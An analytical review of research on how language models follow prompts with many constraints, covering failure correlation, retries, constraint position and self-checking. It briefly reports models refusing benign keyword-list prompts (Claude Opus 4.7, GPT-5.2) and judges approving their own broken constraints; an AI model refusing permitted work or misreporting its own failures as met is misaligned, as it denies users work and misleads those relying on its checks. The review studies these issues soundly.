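The model meets each rule 60% of the time and both rules 36% of the time, which is the product of the two rates, so phi is zero. If attempts were independent across the whole set, at least one of five would meet both rules for 89% of the bicycles. The actual figure is 63%, because the model keeps breaking the same rule for the same bicycle.

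If the same bicycles were hard for both rules, phi would be 0.67. The model would meet both rules in 52% of single attempts, and five attempts would raise that only to 59%. Retries help little whether or not the same bicycles are hard for both rules. A small gain therefore shows that failures are concentrated in particular prompts, but not whether those prompts make all their constraints hard. A tester can find that out only by checking every constraint in every attempt.

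If GPT-5.2 had refused at random 40% of the time, only 1% of prompts would have drawn five refusals in a row, and retries would have removed nearly all the failures they caused. Yet GPT-5.2 gained no more from retries than Llama 4 Maverick, which almost never refuses. GPT-5.2 most likely refused the same prompts each time. A refusal makes the constraints within a response fail together, but whether the model refuses seems to depend on the prompt.

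Some of the shortfall may also come from the benchmark, because some of the prompts that no model satisfied may be impossible, and more attempts would not help with those.

### Rewording the prompt

A failure might belong to the exact words of a prompt or to the task behind them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* tests this with IFEval++, which turns each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten. Besides the original, a group contains:

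- three versions that say the same thing in other words
- three with an extra, compatible constraint that the verifier ignores
- three that change a detail of the constraint, such as 400 words to 450, or put the same constraint in a different task

The December 2025 paper covers 46 models and measures reliable@10, the share of groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, passing 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the groups, and Qwen3 0.6B had the largest.

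| Model | Original prompts passed | All ten passed | All ten passed if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

The drops are a sign of unreliability for users, as the paper says, but they are much smaller than they would be if models passed or failed each version of a prompt independently. Models evidently tend to pass or fail a whole group of related prompts. The last column predicts the pass rate under independence by raising the original pass rate to the tenth power, which assumes that the new versions are as hard as the original. If they are harder, the true prediction is lower and the gap between it and the observed rate is wider.

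Rewording a prompt causes fewer failures than the other changes. GPT-5 passed the original and all three paraphrases in 90.4% of groups, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three versions with an extra constraint. For Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 41.4% and 33.3%. If the four outcomes were independent, Qwen3 0.6B would have passed the original and all three paraphrases in 11% of groups instead of 41.4%.

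Small changes to a prompt can still turn success into failure. In a pilot with Qwen3 8B, the researchers varied the number in the word-count rule of 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of them fail. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so chance variation between attempts should have little effect on these results.

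The paper also found that drawing several responses and rejecting the bad ones improved reliability more than the other remedies tested. With this method, Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable of the open models. The smaller model could therefore avoid many of its failures on another attempt, even though prompts differ in difficulty.

IFEval++ provides little evidence about whether failures on different constraints cluster. More than half of IFEval's prompts contain only one constraint. Reliable@10 also counts whole prompts, so a model that breaks the same constraint in every version of a prompt gets the same result as one that breaks a different constraint each time.

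### Is there a state that moves several constraints together?

Vasileva looked for a "compliance mode", a state in which a model prioritizes satisfying all its constraints at once. She divided prompts into thirds by difficulty and measured how far the rate of satisfying every constraint exceeded the product of the rates for each constraint. The gap was about 33 percentage points for the easiest third and 18 for the hardest, and she concluded, without examining the models' internals, that no such mode exists.

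The test cannot support that conclusion. The paper's main text says a compliance mode should produce a larger surplus on easy prompts, while the appendix says the surplus should be larger on hard prompts, yet both present the same result as evidence against a compliance mode. The comparison probably also includes the false surplus that comes from pooling rates over k.

The model's state could also change during a response, making it gradually less likely to follow its instructions. Vasileva found that 71% of genuine violations of the letter ban first occurred in the opening fifth of the response. This is limited evidence against a gradual decline, because the position of the first violation does not show how well the model followed the rule later. The banned letters are fairly common, so a model that failed to follow the ban throughout would also break it early.

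More direct evidence comes from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each token before choosing the next one. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether a response would follow an instruction. They used small, now old models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families. The probes worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction.

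If a general state affected a model's compliance with every kind of instruction, a probe trained on keyword rules should pick up part of the same signal for length rules. The probes' failure to generalise suggests that no single direction in the hidden states tracks compliance with all instructions, at least in these models, but it does not rule out a more complicated shared signal. Each prompt also contained only one type of instruction, so the experiment could not show whether failures on two constraints tend to occur together.

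Heo and colleagues also shifted the hidden states along the direction they had found, which made the models follow instructions slightly more often. The direction therefore has some influence on whether models follow instructions, as well as predicting it. The direction was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty, which fits the finding that rewording a prompt can change the result.

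The measured effect probably comes from the prompt rather than from a changing state. Before a model writes anything, its hidden states depend only on the prompt, so they are the same on every attempt and differ only after the model has chosen its first words. A signal read before then can explain why one prompt succeeds more often than another, but not why the same prompt succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

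Later work examines how models represent instructions. *SAIF* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many separate features, to find those linked to an instruction and steer the model with them. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) gave Mistral and Llama models the same questions with and without a request to think step by step, and found distinct hidden states in the two cases. A model's hidden states can reflect an instruction even when the model fails to follow it.

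*Representations in Motion* (2026) measures how a model's hidden states change direction from layer to layer when a prompt tells it to behave in a certain way, such as to lie. The pattern was weaker in models that did not follow the instruction reliably, such as Olmo 3 7B on the lying task. This result compares models, each given a single controlling prompt, so it doesn't show whether one model has good and bad responses. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that internal states improved estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction but remained inadequate in complex cases.

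None of these results shows a response-wide state that affects several constraints at once. To test for one directly, researchers could write prompts that each contain several unrelated constraints, collect many responses to each prompt, and record the model's hidden states a few words into every response. They could then train a probe to predict failures on one constraint and check whether it also predicts failures on the others among responses to the same prompt. Prompts that a model refuses only some of the time would be the natural place to start, since refusal is the one such state already visible in the text.

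## Does a constraint's place in the prompt decide which ones are dropped together?

None of the studies cited here shows that a constraint's place in the prompt decides which constraints are dropped together. A constraint's place changed how often models met it by several percentage points in some tests and had no detectable effect in others. But these tests compare average success rates at different places, and averages cannot show whether adjacent constraints fail in the same responses.

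### How position could make failures cluster

A model might overlook several neighbouring constraints in a list together, or follow the list up to some point and ignore the rest. Either pattern would create correlation between failures, provided that the overlooked part varies from one response to the next.

A graph of success rate against position in the prompt can't show whether constraints are dropped together. Suppose a prompt lists ten constraints. In 80% of responses, the model considers all ten and meets each one 95% of the time, independently. In the other 20%, it treats the first five the same way but ignores the last five and fails them all. Overall, it meets each of the first five 95% of the time, each of the last five 76% of the time, and all ten 48% of the time. If failures were independent and the ten individual rates stayed the same, the graph would be identical, but the model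 would meet all ten only 20% of the time, and the phi coefficient between any two of the last five would be zero instead of 0.79.

Failures can also cluster when a graph of compliance by position is flat. Suppose a model is given ten constraints, listed as five pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). In half of its responses it skips one pair, each equally often, and otherwise it follows everything. It meets each constraint 90% of the time, but it meets all ten in 50% of responses, compared with 35% if failures were independent.

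Many benchmarks shuffle the constraints in each prompt. If the slot affects the success rate and nothing else links the outcomes, shuffling makes the correlation slightly negative, because two constraints cannot both occupy the best slot. For k slots with an average success rate of p,

phi = −(variance of the success rates across slots) ÷ ((k − 1) × p(1 − p))

If a prompt has two constraints and the model satisfies the one in the first slot 100% of the time and the one in the second 80% of the time, phi is −0.11 and the joint rate is 80% instead of 81%. If a prompt has ten constraints, with success rates of 95% in five slots and 85% in the other five, phi is only −0.003 and the joint rate is 34.3% instead of 34.9%.

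Shuffling also obscures real clustering. In the earlier example, where the model sometimes ignored the last five constraints, shuffling would give every pair a phi of 0.25. An analyst would have to sort the verdicts by slot to see that the failures cluster only at the end of the list.

### Lists of up to 500 keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a benchmark called IFScale. Each prompt asks for a business report and lists 10 to 500 keywords, each as a separate instruction to include that exact word. The researchers ran five prompts at each list length and used a program to search the reports for the keywords.

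| Model | 100 keywords | 250 keywords | 500 keywords | Primacy ratio at 500 | Omitted per altered keyword at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 85% | 69% | 1.78 | 7 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 98% | 98% | 63% | 1.69 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 73% | 53% | 1.39 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 74% | 49% | 1.29 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 22% | 15% | 1.14 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27% | 9% | 7% | 1.05 | 35 |

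Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model at 500 keywords. Both it and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to at least 150 keywords, then declined faster. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly constant rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off. Accuracy here is the rate for single keywords.

The *primacy ratio* is the error rate in the last third of the list divided by the error rate in the first third. It typically peaked at 150 to 200 keywords and then fell towards 1. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude from this fall that overwhelmed models fail uniformly across the list. But the ratio cannot be far above 1 when a model misses nearly everything. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 1.05 at 500 keywords, yet it included about 9% of the first third and only 4% of the last, assuming that the middle third lay halfway between. Not every model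 favoured early keywords. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning turned on and 250 keywords, missed words in the first third about twice as often as words in the last.

Even a large primacy effect adds almost no correlation between failures. With 500 keywords, and on the same assumption about the middle third, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 22% of the first third and 40% of the last. When the words are in random order, those rates imply a phi of about −0.00005.

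The spread in accuracy between runs is more informative. IFScale's vocabulary has exactly 500 words, so at the maximum length all five prompts contain the same constraints in different orders. If failures were independent, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy between runs would be at most about two percentage points. A larger spread means that keywords tend to be included or omitted together in the same report.

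| Model at 500 keywords | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Average phi that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 2.6 points | 0.001 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 63% | 10.6 points | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% | 14.0 points | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 40.4 points | 0.81 |

Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, but chance is very unlikely to produce spreads five to twenty times larger than expected. Llama 4 Maverick's numbers would fit one report with all 500 keywords and four with about 10% of them. Clustering is probably stronger in unfiltered output, because the researchers repeated any run that produced a refusal, a bare list of words or an incoherent report.

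This clustering could come from the length of the reports rather than the position of the keywords. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, which leaves little room for anything besides the keywords. A report shorter than usual would omit keywords from every part of the list.

The researchers also separated omitted keywords from altered ones, such as "strategic" in place of "strategy". Omissions became the main type of error as the lists grew, which fits the idea that models drop constraints rather than attempt them and fail. However, this method slightly overstates the shift, because a word counts as altered only if it matches at least the first 80% of the keyword's letters. "Accountable" in place of "accountability", which the paper gives as an example of an alteration, would count as an omission.

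In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test with newer models and up to 10,000 words. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, models now start losing track at about 2,000 keywords, up from 200–300. The company reports that GPT-5.5 included 99% of keywords in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize describes the post as a precursor to a formal paper, and it made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

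Most of the failures that Arize describes are single problems that can make a response miss several keywords at once. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts whose words looked dangerous in combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with an apology. If a model worked through the keywords in order, an unfinished report would be missing those at the end of the list, but the post does not give the positions of the missing words.

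The type of constraint matters more than the number of constraints. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.5 met 53% of constraints when a prompt contained twelve of mixed types.

### Ordering constraints by difficulty

*Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hard constraints should come first. They combined 200 requests with ten sets of seven IFEval-style constraints and put each set in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts. They ranked constraint types by how often a model met them and scored each order from −1 (easiest first) to +1 (hardest first). The six models included Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini.

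In one version of the test, a single prompt contained all seven constraints. In the other, the user made the request first and then added the constraints one message at a time, and only the final response counted. These are the success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Constraint | One prompt, easiest first | One prompt, hardest first | Separate messages, easiest first | Separate messages, hardest first |
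|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| Response language | 28% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| No commas | 23% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
| Fixed ending or quotation marks around the response | 63% | 57% | 11% | 73% |
| Postscript or placeholders | 81% | 75% | 17% | 87% |
| Average over all constraints | 53% | 61% | 44% | 71% |
| All seven met | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 4.0% |

With a single prompt, putting the hardest constraints first raised the average by about eight points. Most of the gain came from a few types, especially the response language and the ban on commas. Qwen2.5 7B gained about five points. The effect was much larger when the constraints came in separate messages, at 26 points for Llama 3 8B, but this probably reflects revision more than position in a list, because the model rewrites its answer after each message and can undo what it did before. Easy constraints such as postscripts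 and placeholders scored poorly when they came early and had to be kept through later revisions.

The single-prompt results suggest that order changed the rates more than it changed the clustering. If the seven constraints were independent and equally difficult, the joint rate would be the average rate raised to the seventh power, which is 1.2% for the easiest-first order and 3.1% for the hardest-first order. The actual joint rate rose by 1.6 points, close to the predicted 1.9. When the constraints came in separate messages with the hardest first, the same calculation predicts 8.9%, more than twice the observed 4.0%. Unequal difficulty and revisions that fix one constraint by breaking another could each account for part of that shortfall.

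Zeng and colleagues also estimated how strongly each constraint influenced Llama 3 8B's output. The constraints' total influence was greatest when the hardest came first, and types of constraint with more influence tended to have higher success rates. These estimates are averages over 200 prompts, so we can't tell from them whether neighbouring constraints lose influence in the same response.

The direction of the bias also differs between models. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment by Li et al. with lists of 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B favoured words near the start of the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B favoured words near the end.

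### Two tests without a clear position effect

Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and checked whether the pass rate rose or fell with position. Across prompts with 2 to 12 constraints, the rank correlation between position and pass rate averaged 0.029 in absolute value. It was statistically significant at five of the eleven list lengths, but its sign varied, from +0.046 with 3 constraints to −0.073 with 5.

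She calls these correlations negligible because position explains less than 0.5% of the variance, but that measure makes differences in pass/fail outcomes look small. If she calculated them from individual verdicts, the correlation at k = 5 corresponds to a drop of about 10 percentage points in the pass rate from the first slot to the last, and the correlation of 0.029 at k = 8 corresponds to about 4 points. The changes in the correlations' direction are better evidence against a general preference for early or late constraints. But pooling 15 models could cancel out opposite preferences, and a straight-line trend would miss a dip in the middle of the list.

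Her result is compatible with the experiment on difficulty. She cites an order effect of up to 25%, but that figure comes from constraints given in separate messages. Her own prompts set all their constraints at once, so the relevant comparison is the gain of up to eight points in a single prompt. Shuffling also measures a different quantity, the advantage of a slot averaged over all types of constraint. If moving a language rule to the front helped a great deal and moving a postscript rule there didn't help at all, a shuffled test would average the two effects.

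McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested position in a longer text. Coding agents read a configuration file of project rules at the start of each session. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment and placed that rule at one of five positions in a 250-line file. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

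| Line containing the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The difference between positions was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). The gap between the top and bottom of the file was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points is therefore too strong. Splitting the rules across several files, changing the file's length from 25 to 500 lines and adding a contradictory rule also had no detectable effect.

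The number of constraints alone does not explain why these studies differ, because Vasileva's range of 2 to 12 includes the seven used in the difficulty experiment. The clearest effects of position appear in IFScale, where 2025 models had to track hundreds of similar keywords. McMillan's file was also long, but he measured only one simple rule, on a newer model. An experiment that varied only the prompt's length would help separate these explanations.

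In McMillan's sessions, a function's position in the output had a larger effect on compliance than the rule's position in the file. The odds that a function included the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and McMillan had not planned this analysis. If several rules apply to every function, compliance with all of them could decline together.

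Later constraints can also fail together for a simpler reason, which is that the model doesn't finish its answer. In LongGenBench, a test Kutomanov discusses, models write diaries or building plans with required facts in particular parts. Qwen2 72B wrote 94% of the requested parts when the target length was 16,000 tokens, but only 66% at 32,000. The facts that belonged in the unwritten parts were all missing, wherever the prompt had mentioned them.

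### Emphasis, repetition and grouping

A constraint can also stand out because the prompt repeats it, sets it under a heading or puts it in capitals. The evidence is best for repetition. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark by Epstein et al. that Kutomanov reviews, instructions accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share of instructions that models followed by an average of 22 percentage points across three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This gain may not be due to repetition alone, because the repeated instructions were also grouped together and placed last. In 2026 Mittal found that when a second task reduced compliance with an instruction, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

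The layout of a list of rules seems to matter less than its length. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules in different formats, either in the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, or in the user's message. No format was best for every model, and the better place for the rules also varied. With 80 rules, almost no response followed all of them, whatever the format or placement.

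The effect of grouping related instructions is hard to isolate because researchers usually make other changes at the same time, as Anand and Chattaraj did in their rewritten prompts. None of the results cited here separates the effect of capitals, bold type or headings from that of other changes.

As with position, making constraints more noticeable can raise their success rates without making them fail together more often. A heading would create correlation if the model sometimes skipped the whole section beneath it. Researchers could test for this by giving the same constraints with and without headings and checking whether those under one heading fail together more often than they do without it.

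### What would show that neighbours are dropped together?

The test requires a record of which slots failed in each response. If a model misses m of k constraints and the misses fall in random slots, the expected number of adjacent pairs in which both fail is

m(m − 1) ÷ k

For a list of 100 keywords with 20 missing, this formula gives an expected 3.8 pairs of adjacent misses. If the model had skipped 20 keywords in a row, there would be 19. The formula takes the number of misses in each response as given, so a generally bad response does not by itself suggest that neighbouring keywords fail together. A tendency to miss later keywords raises the expected count only slightly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at 500 keywords, it would go from about 48 pairs to 51.

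The order of the constraints has to be random, or neighbours may fail together because they are similar. A stricter test would put the same constraints in many orders, with several attempts at each, and compare phi for the same two constraints when they are adjacent and when they are far apart. If neighbours lose attention together, phi should fall as the two constraints move further apart. If the model stops following the list at some point, it should miss every constraint from there to the end.

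None of the studies cited here reports this comparison, but much of the necessary data is public. Jaroslawicz and colleagues released their benchmark and results, and Vasileva released her prompts and the models' outputs. Kutomanov's open data on GPT-4o mini include the rule's number in the list for each of 642,430 word replacements. McMillan measured only one rule, so his sessions cannot answer the question. Adding a second annotation rule, next to the first in half of the sessions and far from it in the rest, would extend the test to coding agents.

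## Does the model notice its own constraint failures?

Models often miss their own constraint failures, although the strongest models catch most of them. When twelve models checked their own answers to IFEval prompts, GPT-5 marked 22% of the constraints it had broken as satisfied, and Qwen3 235B marked 80%. Both also marked many constraints that other models had broken as satisfied, so much of the problem is weak checking in general rather than a particular difficulty with their own mistakes.

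### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose 20% of a model's responses break at least one constraint, and a checker reads every response before the user does. If the checker misses 30% of the failures and the model repairs the rest, 6% of responses still fail (0.20 × 0.30). If the model checks its own responses instead and misses 70% of the failures, 14% still fail.

The key measure is how likely a model is to mark a constraint as met when it has just broken it. The model has a blind spot for its own mistakes if it is more likely to do this than to approve equally obvious failures by other models.

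Real repairs are less reliable than the example assumes, and a second look can also spoil a good response. Allowing for both,

share still failing = f × [m + (1 − m)(1 − r)] + (1 − f) × d

where f is the share of first drafts that fail, m the miss rate, r the chance that a rewrite fixes a detected failure, and d the chance that the second look ruins a good draft. With f = 20%, m = 30%, r = 50% and d = 5%, 17% of responses still fail. The checker caught 70% of the failures, yet the joint success rate rose by only three points.

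A second check helps only if the checker doesn't always miss the same failures. A checker that misses a random 30% of failures each time would leave 1.8% of responses failing after two rounds, while one that always misses the same 30% would leave 6% after any number of rounds. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a similar limit in a synthetic training experiment, where a verifier approved every answer in one region of the inputs. Training removed errors elsewhere but left most of the errors in that region.

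Clustered failures are easier to catch if the model writes a completely new response whenever a checker flags any failure. If the checker detects each broken constraint 70% of the time, independently, it overlooks a response with one failure 30% of the time and a response with three failures only 3% of the time. But if the model repairs only the flagged constraints, 66% of the responses with three failures keep at least one of them.

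### Own failures and other models' failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the miss rate directly. Twelve models answered IFEval's 541 prompts, and each model then judged all the responses, one constraint at a time. IFEval's programs supplied the correct verdicts. These are the shares of broken constraints that seven of the judges approved:

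| Judge | Own failures approved | Unrelated models' failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% (7 of 32) | 14.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% (21 of 87) | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% (23 of 64) | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8% (44 of 96) | 39.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% (53 of 67) | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0% (52 of 65) | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% (94 of 99) | 87.6% |

Eleven of the twelve judges were more lenient towards their own failures than towards other models' failures, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 broke so few constraints that its miss rate on its own failures could be well below or well above its miss rate on other models' failures.

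The choice of judge matters far more than whether the judge wrote the response. Qwen3 235B broke 65 of 834 constraints and overlooked 52 of them when it checked its own responses. A checker with GPT-5's average miss rate on responses from unrelated models would have overlooked about ten.

These differences barely show up in accuracy. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the programs on 89% of verdicts, but the twelve models had met about 90% of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would have done just as well. GPT-5 caught most failures, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 91%. Its remaining errors imply that it rejected roughly 8% of the met constraints. Because met constraints were so much more common than failed ones, nearly half of its rejections were wrong.

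The prompt may have understated some judges' ability. It allowed only a verdict, so a model without a separate reasoning stage could not write out a word count before deciding. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% by default to 92% with low reasoning effort. The ratio of its miss rate on its own responses to its miss rate on unrelated models' responses also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. This ratio can rise even when both rates fall, so the model may still have become better at checking its own work.

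GPT-5 strongly favored its own work when judging computer programs. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether solutions to LiveCodeBench problems would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly approved 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 2% for unrelated models. This was partly because its mistakes were harder to spot than those of weaker models, but on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to approve its own program. Unlike checking for a banned comma, judging a program without running it requires a model to work out the right answer, so the model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

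These judges also share errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch's did. A majority vote of five judges from different companies did not significantly reduce self-preference on IFEval for any of them. On the few constraints that all twelve models had broken, the five judges agreed more often than expected by chance. The correct verdict there was always "not met", so the extra agreement must come from judges approving the same failures.

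### GPT-4o as a judge of long lists

A judge that misses individual failures can greatly overstate the joint success rate. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of rule-based programs on ManyIFEval:

| Constraints in the prompt | Met all, according to the programs | Met all, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The responses were almost certainly GPT-4o's own, because the programs' figures match its joint success rates at five and ten constraints.

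Harada and colleagues conclude that the judge, GPT-4o, inflates scores more as the list grows. The inflation rose from 24 percentage points at k = 5 to 44 at k = 10, but there were also more failing responses at k = 10 for it to approve wrongly. GPT-4o must have approved at least 57% of the failing responses at k = 5 and at least 56% at k = 10, so it may have been equally likely to approve a failing response at both lengths.

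Even a constant rate is surprising, because failing responses break more constraints at k = 10 (about 1.9 on average, against 1.3 at k = 5), and the judge needs to detect only one to reject a response. If GPT-4o raised no false alarms and missed each failure independently, the result at k = 5 implies a miss rate of about 62%, and it would have approved about 45% of the failing responses at k = 10. It approved more than that, which suggests that its misses cluster, either because it misses several failures in the same response or because long lists produce more failures of a kind it cannot detect. With 216 responses at each k, chance could account for some of the difference.

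### Why a second pass may change nothing

Vasileva gave three models their own responses and asked them to check and revise them. The joint success rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 0.0 for Claude 4.7 Opus. On net, revision repaired about 15% of DeepSeek's first-pass failures, about 10% of GPT-5.5's and none of Claude's. She calls the comparison "directional rather than strictly paired" because some second passes produced no response.

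Those gains do not measure how many failures the models noticed. Three very different second passes would leave a model at 50 successes in 100 responses:

| What the model does | Failures repaired | Good responses spoiled | Final successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices none of the 50 failures | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Notices all 50 but cannot repair any | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Rewrites 40 responses, half of them good | 10 | 10 | 50 |

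Only the first row describes a blind spot. A rewrite can also produce a gain when the model detects no failures, because it is another attempt at the prompt. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro may have added missing answer tags or completed cut-off answers in its second pass without detecting any broken constraints.

Vasileva argues that correction helps the least reliable models most because it fixes borderline responses. This explanation fits DeepSeek's results but not those of the other two models, since Claude 4.7 Opus had more failures to repair than GPT-5.5 and gained less. To separate noticing from repairing, a tester would need to record, for each constraint, whether the first response met it, whether the model marked it as met, and whether the revised response met it.

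Planning before writing did not help either. At k = 8, the fitted rate for individual constraints was about 64% with or without a plan. Two of the three models wrote the requested plan every time and the third did so 56% of the time, so failure to write the plan does not explain the result. A plan can keep a model from overlooking a constraint, but it cannot reveal a miscount in text that has not been written yet. In a reasoning trace that Harada and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 goes through five constraints one by one and concludes that its plan should satisfy them all, although one requires 400 words that it has not yet written.

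### Separating the checker from the writer

An older experiment isolates the effect of better checking. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B answer IFEval prompts and revise its responses for up to ten rounds. One component listed each prompt's constraints, and another checked the response against the list. Mistral did all the writing and revising, so the results differ only because of the list and the checker.

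| Source of the list | Checker | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No second look | None | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 60.1% |
| Benchmark | Mistral | 62.3% |
| Benchmark | Mistral, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | 64.9% |
| Benchmark | GPT-4 | 68.2% |
| Benchmark | IFEval's programs | 80.4% |

Mistral's score did not improve when it checked its responses against its own list, but it rose 20 points when programs checked them. Mistral could repair many of its failures once the programs identified them, but half of the failing responses still failed even with nearly perfect detection.

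Some of the gain from the programs is luck. The same programs checked each draft and produced the final score, so every rewrite gave Mistral another chance to pass. The published figures also come from the best-scoring round for each setting, which could account for some of the smaller gains. In a parallel test on real users' requests, the joint success rate reached 94%, but GPT-4 Turbo was both the checker and the final judge, so the result mainly shows that Mistral could pass GPT-4 Turbo's checks.

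Ferraz and colleagues also tested how well the checkers detect unmet constraints, using 982 human-labelled examples. They scored each checker by F1, which is high only if the checker finds most failures and is usually right when it reports one. Mistral scored 22% and GPT-4 Turbo 66%. Marking every constraint as unmet would have scored 31%. The human labels were uncertain, because the two hired annotators agreed only moderately.

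Two later benchmarks also suggest that detecting errors limits self-correction more than repairing them does, though neither tests stacked constraints of the IFEval kind. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, each with a checklist. Most models improved little over five rounds of revising alone but improved substantially when told what was wrong. Reasoning models tended to keep correcting points they had already addressed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled errors in their own output with how they handled errors from outside. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could otherwise correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced this failure rate by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to fix an error but did not start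 looking for it.

### Which constraints are easier to check than to meet?

A constraint is easier to check than to meet when a violation is visible in one place but avoiding it goes against the model's habits. One request in Ferraz and colleagues' collection asked for a funny holiday tweet without hashtags. All four models they show added hashtags (GPT-4 Turbo's tweet ended with "#NoTagNeeded"), although a checker only has to look for the "#" character to catch the violation.

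Missing elements are harder to notice if the checker does not know what to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models detected omissions in chains of reasoning less often than contradictions or invented facts, which are present in the text. A list of constraints makes finding an omission a simple search, such as checking whether the word "commute" appears in the bicycle description. This may be why the benchmark's list helped Mistral. If the model writes the list itself and forgets a constraint, it can overlook that constraint both when writing the response and when checking it.

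Some constraints take a lot of work to meet but can be checked in small steps. Suppose every sentence must have at least eight words, and the first letters of the sentences must spell DREAM. The writer has to find sentences that satisfy both rules and still make sense, while a checker can go through the finished sentences one at a time.

Exact counts are hard for a model both to meet and to check, because a model that estimates the length of its text while writing may make the same estimate when reading it. Many failures to meet a count are also near misses, which are hard to detect without counting exactly. Checking is easier in one way, because the text is finished and the model can number every word without putting the numbers in the answer. It can't do this if the prompt demands an immediate verdict.

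This weakness matters because counting causes most of the failures in tests like ManyIFEval. When Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on one constraint at a time, seven of the 15 constraint types involved counting, and these would account for about 88% of the failures if all types were equally common. A checker that could not count would miss those failures, even if it were perfect on everything else.

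Some counting failures are obvious. GPT-4o wrote at least four bullet points in a post about sleep when asked for exactly two. That mistake should be noticeable on a second look, even without careful counting.

### What a program can miss

Programs count reliably, but they check only what someone wrote them to check. Vasileva audited responses that had passed her verifiers and found that 82% of those that met a rule requiring code blocks contained empty blocks. The share ranged from 51% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. A repair loop guided by that verifier would not fix the empty blocks, though a person or a model reading the response would probably notice them.

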